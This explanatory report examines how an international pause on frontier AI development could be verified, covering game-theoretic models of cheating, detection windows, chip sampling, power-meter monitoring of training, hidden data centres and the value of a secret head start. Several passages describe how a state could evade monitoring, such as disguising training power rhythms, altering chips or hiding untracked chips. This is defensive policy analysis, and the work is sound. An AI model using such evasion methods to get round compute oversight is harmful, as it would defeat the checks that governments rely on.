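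Catch-up time is how long a trailing programme needs to reach the level of one that has stopped. In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because it has relied heavily on the leader. At the start, 81 per cent of its progress comes from diffusion (knowledge spreading from the leader) and the rest from its own research. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer.

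In a simplified version with constant speeds, the gap is 100 points and the follower initially closes it by 16.7 points a month, 13.3 of which come from diffusion. At that rate, it would catch up in six months. But diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so the follower is still 31 points behind after six months and needs about 12 months to catch up.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that a programme needs four times the computing power to double its research speed, so research speed at a given level of capability doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore faces the same gap but does research faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months if it cheats from the start to 8.61 months if it starts after one year and 5.74 months after two. Catch-up time falls by less than half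 each year because extra chips speed up the follower's own research but not diffusion.

Gan's condition for a safe restart is the timing test with catch-up time as the response window, so detection delay and response delay together must be shorter than the catch-up time. A leader that needs ten months to detect a violation and restart passes at the beginning of the pause but fails a year later because the catch-up time has shrunk, even though nobody has cheated and the capability gap is unchanged. An agreement with a fixed detection deadline could therefore become unsafe without any visible change.

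### Two limits on monitoring

Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the worked example, each gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. If one advances while the other stays paused, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. These payoffs combine assumed values for survival and control over the future with assumed costs and risks. If both keep the agreement, for instance, each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with half of the control, and bears a small cost.

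The model measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of true findings it would produce per month if one side were cheating. The chance of at least one finding within *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). At 0.05 findings a month, the chance of at least one within a year is 45 per cent.

Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. A state that cheats gets the race payoff of 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and 3.2 if not. Keeping the agreement yields 2.5, so it is at least as good as cheating if the chance of being caught in time is 32 per cent or more (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5). This requires at least 0.383 ÷ *w* findings a month, where *w* is the window in months. The minimum is 0.032 a month for a 12-month window and rises as the window gets shorter.

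Monitoring also has to use few enough resources for both countries to accept it. Each unit of *m* is assumed to reduce each country's payoff by 27, which accounts for resources but not the secrets inspectors might learn. Keeping the agreement is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country would accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month.

The two limits meet when the window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. A level of monitoring that deters cheating and that both sides would pay for exists when the window is longer than this, but not when it is shorter. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on the agreement no longer has voluntary support, although Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. By month 24, each country would get only 0.7 after paying for enough monitoring to deter cheating,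 less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

The date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, support would last until month 31.8, near the end of the three-year pause in the example. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, support would end in month 10.9. If both sides also committed to the same verified safety research, the agreement would be worth more to them and support would last until month 25.5.

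All these dates assume that the leader can restart its programme as soon as it has evidence. If it takes one month to respond, the agreement ends at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9, and if it takes two, at month 10.9. By the same formula, a country that needs more than about five months to respond could not support the agreement even on its first day. The United States took almost eight months to return to atmospheric nuclear testing in 1962.

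### Rivals that are nearly equal

The 12-month window applies to a follower whose own research capacity is equivalent to only 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. A stronger follower depends less on diffusion, so it does not slow down much as it approaches the leader. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either side would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would be just enough to make an agreement possible.

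If the two countries start level, a country that cheats is ahead from its first day of work, so the moment it overtakes the other cannot serve as a deadline. Gan instead asks how long a secret programme needs to build a decisive lead. A 12-month lead here means the progress a full-speed programme would have made in its first 12 months if nobody had paused. A cheat with more chips builds that lead sooner.

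| Situation when the pause begins | Window at the start (months) | After 1 year | After 2 years | Support ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower 6 months behind, weak in research (main example) | 12.0 | 8.61 | 5.74 | Month 18.9 |
| Follower 6 months behind, equal computing power, no diffusion | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 | Never starts |
| Level rivals, 6-month lead decisive | 6.0 | 3.26 | 1.71 | Never starts |
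| Level rivals, 12-month lead decisive | 12.0 | 7.02 | 3.86 | Month 12.4 |
| Level rivals, 18-month lead decisive | 18.0 | 11.24 | 6.52 | Month 22.8 |

Between evenly matched rivals, whether an agreement is possible and how long it lasts depend on how large a lead must be before the other side cannot undo it. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement is possible at the assumed cost of monitoring. If the lead must be at least 18 months, the agreement lasts longer than in the main example.

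A stronger leader does not necessarily make the agreement last longer either. If the leader could expect 55 per cent of the control after an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and have more reason to cheat. Support would then end in month 10.8.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the dates as boundaries that follow from the chosen inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The values that governments are assumed to place on survival and control are not based on evidence. The 12-month catch-up time is a judgement from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and the share of progress due to diffusion follows from it. The result is also fragile. If the risk of catastrophe from full-speed development by one country is lowered to 25 per cent, cooperation is worth so little that support for it ends after 0.1 months, or about three days.

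The biggest assumption is that being overtaken is decisive. In the main example, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader ignores it for the full 36 months, the follower passes the frozen leader. It then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about an eighth of the leader's pace. When the pause ends, the leader restarts, retakes the lead and reaches the top level of AI first, in month 39.6. If what matters is who reaches that level first, this follower's cheating never becomes decisive and the timing problem largely disappears. The dates apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it before its rival recovers.

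In the main example, Gan also fixed the leader's opportunity to cheat at 12 months, although the leader's chips multiply during the pause too. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, its opportunity shrinks faster than the follower's and support ends in month 12.4.

The finding that the window shrinks over time is more robust. In every variant that had a window, it was shorter after two years than at the start. This depends only on computing power continuing to grow while capabilities stand still. The window would shrink more slowly if the pause also limited new chips or if the chip industry grew more slowly.

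### Deterring a cheat and warning its rival

An agreement can deter a government from cheating without giving its rival a good chance of finding out in time. Deterrence depends on how much the government expects to gain on average by cheating, while warning depends on how likely the rival is to have evidence in time. In Gan's example, monitoring that is just strong enough to deter has only a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time. The average wait for a finding would be about 31 months, but the follower needs only 12 to catch up.

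The other 68 per cent do no harm as long as nobody cheats. But governments can misjudge their chances or want victory more than their rivals suppose. A government that privately valued an unanswered breakout at 4 instead of 3.2 would cheat, because it would expect about 3.0 from cheating and 2.5 from complying. Its rival would probably learn of the cheating too late.

Timely warning costs far more than deterrence. To catch 90 per cent of breakouts within 12 months, monitoring would have to produce ln(10) ÷ 12, or about 0.19, findings a month. That is six times the rate needed to deter and well above the 0.056 that both sides would pay for. At Gan's assumed price, it would cost each country 5.2, more than twice what the agreement is worth to it. At 0.056 findings a month, monitoring would catch only about 49 per cent of breakouts within 12 months.

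The gap grows during the pause. The last two columns of this table apply Gan's formula to the falling catch-up time.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Findings a month needed to catch 90% in time | Share caught in time at 0.056 findings a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.19 | 49% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 0.22 | 43% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 0.27 | 38% |
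| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 0.32 | 33% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.40 | 27% |

Both countries would agree to pay for 90 per cent detection at the start only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes, and after a year only if it cost about a fifth.

Aarne and Petrie's condition leaves a similar gap. Their example agreement holds as long as the first state to cheat has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning the race. At that limit, if a violation did not lead to catastrophe, the honest state would have only a 26 per cent chance of winning. An American official applying Paul Nitze's standard for effective verification could not certify either agreement.

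Good warning can also fail to deter a government that, like Fred Iklé's violator, expected an arms race anyway. In Gan's terms, such a government gets no more from the agreement than from racing, so no amount of monitoring makes compliance worthwhile. The warning would still help its rival, which could restart in time to preserve its own position.

### When each side sees the other late

The delay before a finding is random in Gan's model. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, use a fixed delay and reach a compatible result. Their players are two profit-seeking firms, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from a halt to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can end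 both firms' profits at any moment. Under restraint, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, both firms advance no faster than safety research.

A firm can develop a model internally before releasing it, so its rival sees new capabilities only after a delay, L. If the firm secretly accelerates, it builds a lead of L × (1 − g), where g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. If g is one half and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work.

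When the rival finds out, it races too. Both then move at top speed, so the cheat's lead stops growing but never shrinks. In Gan's model, by contrast, the leader stays ahead if it restarts before the follower catches up. A warning is worth less when the cheat can keep what it gained before the rival responded.

Whether pacing survives depends on the hazard from racing as well as the lag. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits rise with its own capability, and β the rate at which they fall with its rival's. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing fails however short the lag. If it is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can survive any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even when undetected. If the hazard is between these two limits and always stays below the upper one, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag.

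In one illustration, Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. With a constant hazard of 0.75, if pacing is worth 100 to a firm, racing is worth about 91 when the rival sees it at once and 111 when the rival never does. Racing therefore becomes the better choice once the detection lag is long enough. As in Aarne and Petrie's model, the speed of detection matters only for a middle range of risks.

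The paper suggests shortening the lag by letting outside evaluators track models that a firm has not yet released. For states, the equivalent would be monitoring the chips during training instead of waiting to see what a rival's finished models can do.

Faster monitoring does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper, models two firms in a race. A firm that stops developing cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the delay tends to be too long, the firms may never stop, because if one did, the other would not follow in time. But shorter delays also mean that a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. When each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational and not determined to race whatever happens, somewhat faster monitoring can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, while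 even faster monitoring restores it. Two states trying to stop again after a breach could face the same problem, with each waiting for proof that the other had stopped first.

### What inspection games add

Mathematicians began studying inspectors and cheats during the Cold War. *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector checks whether an inspectee is keeping an obligation that the inspectee may want to violate. The aim is to find the best inspection plan, ideally one that makes compliance the inspectee's better choice. *Compliance Quantified*, by Avenhaus and Canty, uses statistics and game theory to develop such plans.

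Melvin Dresher's 1962 model was an early inspection game, with a nuclear test ban as one possible use. The inspector has only a few inspections to spread over many periods, and the inspectee can count how many remain. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who can commit in advance to a suitable random plan can make the inspectee comply as long as inspections remain. The rival governments in the AI models have no independent inspector, but they could write a random inspection schedule into an agreement.

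*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) separates two kinds of game that closely match the problem of warning. In one, "playing for time", the inspector wants to detect a violation as early as possible. Suppose one error-free surprise inspection happens during the year and another inspection at the end. If the cheat must choose its starting date in advance, the expected detection delay under the best plan is about 4.4 months. If the cheat can wait to see whether the surprise inspection has already happened, the delay rises to six months. With three inspections during the year instead of one, that delay falls to three months.

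In a "critical time" game, all discoveries made before the deadline are worth the same. Suppose the inspected party has three periods in which it could cheat, and error-free inspectors can check two of them. The inspectors do best to make each period equally likely to be checked, which gives them a two-thirds chance of catching a violation in time. To minimise the delay before detection, an inspector needs only technical information, such as the number of inspections and the chance of missing a violation. To know whether the plan deters cheating, the inspector also needs to know how the inspected party values success and failure. In the three-period example, that party complies only if the loss from being caught is more than half the gain from succeeding.

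These older games usually give the cheat a direct loss when inspectors catch it. In the models by Aarne and Petrie, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh, its only loss comes from the rival's return to racing. The older games also fix the critical time for detecting cheating, as nuclear safeguards do, whereas in Gan's model it depends on when in the pause the cheating starts.

The older games include false alarms, which the AI models leave out. In Avenhaus and Krieger's model, inspectors can accuse a state that has not cheated, which harms both sides. A test that produces fewer false alarms generally misses more violations. Governments that tried to catch 90 per cent of breakouts instead of 32 per cent would probably accuse honest rivals more often, and would need time to check each accusation before they abandoned their own restraint.

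## How soon tampering with AI chips would be noticed

The formal models do not specify where evidence of cheating would come from, but technical studies suggest several sources. Inspectors can examine chips, check them against a register, read a data centre's meters and talk to its staff, while intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites. Some of these methods could reveal a forbidden training run on its first day, and others only after it has finished. These timing estimates come mostly from calculations and simulations.

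### Inspecting a sample of chips

Inspectors cannot examine every chip a great power owns, but they can draw a random sample from a register. Shavit (2023) describes how this might work in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* At random moments, each chip would save a copy of its memory and store a short code computed from that copy. During training, a chip's memory holds part of the model's weights, so the code links the chip to a particular training run. An inspector would check the chip's serial number, read the stored codes and look for physical tampering. The owner would have to supply a record of the training run that produced those weights, and the inspectors would test whether the record was genuine.

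The physical check matters because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection.

If the owner has altered a share *p* of the chips, a randomly chosen chip is intact with probability 1 − p. The chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all intact is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

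**1 − (1 − p)^n**

Suppose inspectors examine 300 random chips a month from a fleet of one million and recognise every altered chip they see.

| Altered chips | Share of the fleet | Found within 1 month | Within 3 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 26% | 59% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3% | 9% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.4% |

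With 1,000 altered chips, this programme would average 0.3 findings a month, more than the 0.19 needed to catch 90 per cent of breakouts within a year in Gan's model. With one altered chip, it would average 0.0003 findings a month, about a hundredth of the lower rate needed to deter cheating.

### Training runs and stolen models

Sampling can reveal a large training run because the run needs so many chips. These studies measure computing power in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations. By Shavit's figures, a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year. That is 0.4 per cent of a fleet of one million. Inspectors examining 300 chips a month would have a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of the run's chips in the first month and a 97 per cent chance within three months.

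The chance of detection depends on the size of the fleet. If the state had ten million chips, the same run would use 0.04 per cent of them, and the chance of detection in the first month would be 11 per cent. The inspectors would have to examine ten times as many chips to have the same chance as before.

Extracting a finished model may require altering only one chip. Even if the alteration left a permanent mark, inspectors in this example would take almost 280 years on average to find it. More inspections would not help much, since inspectors would have to examine half the fleet every month for an even chance of finding the chip within a month.

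Preventing extraction therefore depends on monitoring what leaves the data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and then monitoring it closely. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also proposes sensors to detect radio or sound signals that could carry data out. These sensors have to detect the theft as it happens because, as Shavit points out, further copies of the weights may be undetectable.

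Inspectors could also catch tampering before anyone installs the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one in a thousand finished devices at random and examining at least some of those with detailed imaging. They use the same formula, but with *p* as the share of devices tested and *n* as the number compromised. If 1,000 devices were compromised, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching the tampering at this stage. The detection delay would then be zero, because the cheat would not yet have trained anything.

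### When an alteration is hard to see

The figures in the table hold only if inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If 1 per cent of the fleet has been altered and they recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, the chance of detecting the tampering in a given month falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If they recognise one in ten, it falls to 26 per cent.

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because they are calculated as if each inspection were independent. A state would probably alter all its chips in the same way, so inspectors who missed the alteration on one chip would tend to miss it on the rest. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the state has found a method inspectors cannot detect, their chance of catching the state cannot exceed 60 per cent, however many chips they examine.

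Cankaya notes in a draft that a state could practise in private on copies of the monitoring equipment and use only the attacks that had worked reliably. Cankaya considers complete protection against tampering by a highly capable adversary unlikely in the near term, if possible at all. Aarne and Petrie likewise doubt that an enclosure could at first keep out an owner with unrestricted access.

Both proposals therefore try to prevent the owner from being alone with a chip. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring who enters a data centre and which devices they touch. Aarne and Petrie suggest tamper-resistant cameras and chips that log when they are switched on and off. The owner would then have to explain any gap, such as a chip being off for six hours, even if an inspector could not see what an engineer did to it.

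A missing chip is easier to detect than an altered one, because the owner cannot produce it when an inspector asks to see the chip with that serial number. The same sampling formula applies, with *p* as the share of chips missing, and inspectors do not need a microscope. A state could falsely report missing chips as broken, so Aarne and Petrie want owners to dispose of failed chips verifiably, for instance by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction.

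This kind of counting could begin soon. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could use existing technology to count the chips in data centres and install cameras there, provided governments let them in.

### Evidence during the run and after it

In his worked examples, Shavit sets a target of a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. If the run lasted six months, the evidence might arrive seven months after it began, when the state would already have the model. Meeting that target would take few inspections for the largest runs, about 60 a year in a fleet of 100,000 chips for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

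Shavit suggests catching a run before it finishes by lowering the size at which a run counts as a violation and sampling chips continuously. Cutting that size to a tenth requires roughly ten times as many inspections. Catching the same run when it was a tenth complete would take about 600 inspections a year, still a small share of the fleet. For a run the size of GPT-3, a model from 2020, the number would rise from about 24,000 to 240,000, more than twice the number of chips in the fleet.

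Reports from the chips themselves could reveal tampering much sooner. If a chip stops reporting or fails a location check, the rival country could know the same day. But a successfully altered chip keeps sending normal reports, so this monitoring mostly catches clumsy tampering.

Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices attached to the chips' cables and power supplies. A network tap intercepts the data that chips exchange during training. In Cankaya's version, the owner keeps the data and the tap sends the rival only codes computed from it. The rival can later pick a code at random and require the owner to enter the matching data into a sealed checking system. The rival would notice promptly if a tap stopped sending codes, but it would discover that a declared job was false only when it happened to choose that job for checking.

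Metering a data centre's power is a simpler way to detect training. Chips training a model together pause about once a second to exchange results, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings from a data centre that claimed to be only running finished models, the program caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of honest cases.

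They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and only one worked well. In its strongest form it hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the operator also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model with the disguise. It would therefore have to run more chips or train for longer, and either would make it easier to catch.

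Detection within a day would be far faster than sampling allows, but nobody has yet tested the method at a real data centre with many chips. The method distinguishes training from other work, so it is less useful if the agreement allows some training at the same site. It also responds to any load with a rhythm similar to that of training. Kimpson and colleagues set the false-alarm rate for a day's observation at 0.1 per cent, so a country with 1,000 monitored sites would have about one false alarm a day.

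People are the other source of early evidence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple and ready to use, unlike most technical methods. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for front companies, unexplained buildings and AI researchers whose habits suddenly change. An agency might learn of a plan before anyone alters a chip, but it might also take years. The Soviet biological weapons programme had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for more than 14 years when Vladimir Pasechnik defected.

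With most of these methods, the first alarm is not yet usable evidence. Cankaya points out that a mismatched code could result from cheating, a hardware fault or an error in the checking software. If states treat every fault as cheating, the agreement will collapse, but if they accept faults as an excuse, a cheating state will use it. The draft proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its usual errors and agreeing on steps by which the owner reveals more and more until the cause is clear, though a government could drag those steps out.

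### Chips in hidden buildings

None of the methods for declared data centres can reveal what is inside an undeclared building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 possible verification mechanisms, lists those aimed at covert projects separately.

Satellites can find very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that a facility with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s is still mostly detectable if its owner does not try to hide it. It draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusual for a building its size. A site with about 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive outward signs.

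The 10,000 figure is approximate because it comes from a single test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state worked to conceal it.

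There are also enough untracked chips to fill such a site. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips made so far, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but that roughly a million would remain untraced. If the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for untracked chips only once, when the agreement began. But a state that hid 50,000 chips from that search could use them years later without tampering with anything.

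A cheat could also divide a training run among many small sites that exchange results over the internet. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines how an electricity grid might reveal them. The smallest sites in the study have 16 H100s, the most that a proposed treaty would let anyone keep unregistered. Each site draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Few businesses use power so steadily, so a site with its own meter would stand out.

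Utilities already find secret loads of this size. In British Columbia in the early 2010s, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, and Parshall estimates each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent, mainly with new meters and partly by comparing the power entering a line with the power its customers paid for. That comparison would not reveal a group of chips hidden inside a larger business that paid for all its power.

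Parshall turns to random inspections for those sites. Parshall assumes that a business could hide the chips if its average power use was at least five times theirs, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States for a 16-chip site. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in two years would take about 130 such sites, and inspectors would need to find only one.

| Size of the hidden run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year if every visit to a hidden site succeeds | If half of those visits succeed |
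|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

These inspection programmes would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years. Larger runs take fewer inspections to detect because they need more sites. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 2,649 inspections a year, or about 6,700 if the inspectors did not know how big the sites were. Parshall compares the totals with the roughly 30,000 workplace inspections that the American safety agency OSHA carries out each year.

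That is a fair comparison for a government looking for a company's secret chips on its own territory. New START, which allowed 18 inspections a year, is a better comparison for great powers inspecting each other. Parshall also assumes that the grid readings are genuine and leaves out sites that generate their own power. A government hiding its own project could falsify the readings or put the chips on military bases. The inspection counts are therefore close to a best case for catching a state.

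### Two years is usually too late

Parshall chose two years because that is about the longest a training run would be worth continuing under a treaty that slowed progress. If chips and methods improve quickly, a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake a long run. At today's rates of improvement, Parshall estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about 4.5 months.

A two-year search may therefore find a slow secret run before the run finishes, but two years is longer than most of the response windows in the formal models, many of which are a year or less. Two years is also an upper limit, and the first finding could come much sooner. With 2,649 inspections a year, the chance of finding a run of 10²⁶ operations is about 43 per cent after 4.5 months, 50 per cent after 5.5 months, and 78 per cent after a year. A rival that needed five months to respond within a ten-month window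 would have to learn of the run in the first five months, and its chance of doing so would be slightly less than even.

Inspectors would have to make about 14,000 visits a year to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the same 131 sites within 4.5 months. But a cheat that wanted to finish the run in 4.5 months would need about five times as many sites. That would make it easier to find, and about 2,650 visits a year would again be enough. For a run of 10²⁵ operations spread over two years, finding a site within 4.5 months would take almost 130,000 visits a year, more than four times OSHA's total.

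The estimates for different violations are so far apart that one detection delay for "tampering" would be misleading.

| Violation | How the rival finds out | Time to first evidence | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret training in a declared data centre | Power meter | One day, for at least 87% of disguised runs | Simulations match real data centres |
| Training on 1% of a declared fleet | 300 random chip inspections a month | One month, with 95% probability | Inspectors recognise every alteration |
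| Training run above an agreed size | Stored memory records | Within 30 days of the run's end, with 90% probability | The chips' records are genuine |
| Run of 10²⁶ operations on hidden 16-chip sites | 2,649 building inspections a year | Five and a half months in half of cases, two years in 95% | Grid data are honest and every visit to a hidden site succeeds |
| Extraction of one model | Random chip inspections | Too long to be useful | The alteration leaves a lasting mark |

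### The price of faster detection

More frequent and more detailed inspections reveal tampering sooner, but they also show a rival more than whether the state is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other decides how to react. For a deal to work, monitoring must make cheating likely enough to be caught that the first state complies, without revealing so much about its weaknesses that the second is tempted to break the deal and exploit them. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so the states make no deal even though both would save money by disarming.

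They find the problem in several periods. Iraq, they argue, had nothing to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed that the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

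AI chips fit this pattern badly. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are doing, and the same chips may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, that even summary reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, how often its chips fail and how quickly a country could redirect them to an urgent project. A rival could also store the reports and study them years later with better AI.

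Continuous reporting detects cheating fastest but probably reveals the most information. A meter that measures only a building's total power use should reveal less than a tap on the cables between chips, which is one reason to develop power monitoring further. Cankaya's design also tries to ease the conflict between speed and secrecy by keeping the data in the owner's building and releasing only answers in an agreed form. Daley wants every monitoring channel to work this way and to let the inspected state check what its rival has collected. But Daley writes that it is still conjecture whether such a system could withstand another state's efforts to get around it.

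Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would both continue developing AI without a limit, but would declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them. Daley calls the benefit "reciprocal warning", since each state would be less likely to be surprised by the other. This requires evidence during training. A state that learns of a run only after its rival has trained and copied the model has "information, not a warning". By that standard, Shavit's 30 days after the end of a run would be too late, and inspectors would have to use the more expensive rolling samples or monitor the run as it happened.

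A state that is behind has reason to want reciprocal warning. The leader would accept such warning only if it did not expect a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if being surprised would hurt it more than secrecy would help it. If a large enough lead would be decisive, Daley expects the leader to refuse, because early warning would help the other side catch up or interfere. States are therefore least likely to agree to fast monitoring when slow detection would do the most damage.

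Even willing governments would have to bargain over the number of inspections. Early in 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept and how much access it would give to possible spies. Daley notes that neither figure came from seismologists. The two governments did not agree on a number, which helps explain why the treaty they signed later that year still allowed underground tests.

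## How much a secret head start would be worth in frontier AI

A rival might notice tampering within a day or only after two years, depending on the violation. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much the cheater gains from each month of secret work. Researchers have measured how quickly AI models improve, how far followers trail leaders and how much AI now helps with AI research. Nobody has measured a secret programme, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much time a rival might have to respond.

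### Converting months into capability

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to the model. The time horizon is the task length, measured by how long those people take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that AI models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

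If one state stops and another secretly continues at this rate for *t* months, the second state's time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6).

| Head start | Growth in time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 272 hours, or almost seven working weeks |

This calculation is based on a trend among large companies that hire openly, buy more chips every year and learn from one another's products. It is not a forecast for a secret programme, which would probably move more slowly.

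The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Within that margin, a 12-month head start would be worth a time horizon 8 to 13 times as long. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that affects every model equally would not change the size of a head start, which is the ratio between two models' horizons.

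Equal ratios in task length do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models are now well past the 30-minute mark.

A more serious doubt is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to other work. METR also asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon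 and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. The slower growth matters more here than the lower level. If horizons on real work took twice as long to double, a six-month head start would give a horizon only 1.8 times as long.

### Why the gap between American and Chinese models is a poor guide

The current gap between leading American models and the best Chinese ones might seem to offer a more direct estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took models whose weights anyone can download and found when a public closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its developer released the weights on 4 November.

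Other measures give longer gaps. The most capable open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October.

The lags of three to seven months are between two sides that are both racing, so they don't show how quickly a state that discovered cheating could catch up. A follower that stays three months behind for a year has matched the leader's speed but hasn't caught up. A state coming out of a pause would also need time to reassemble its teams and restart its data centres, which the figures don't include.

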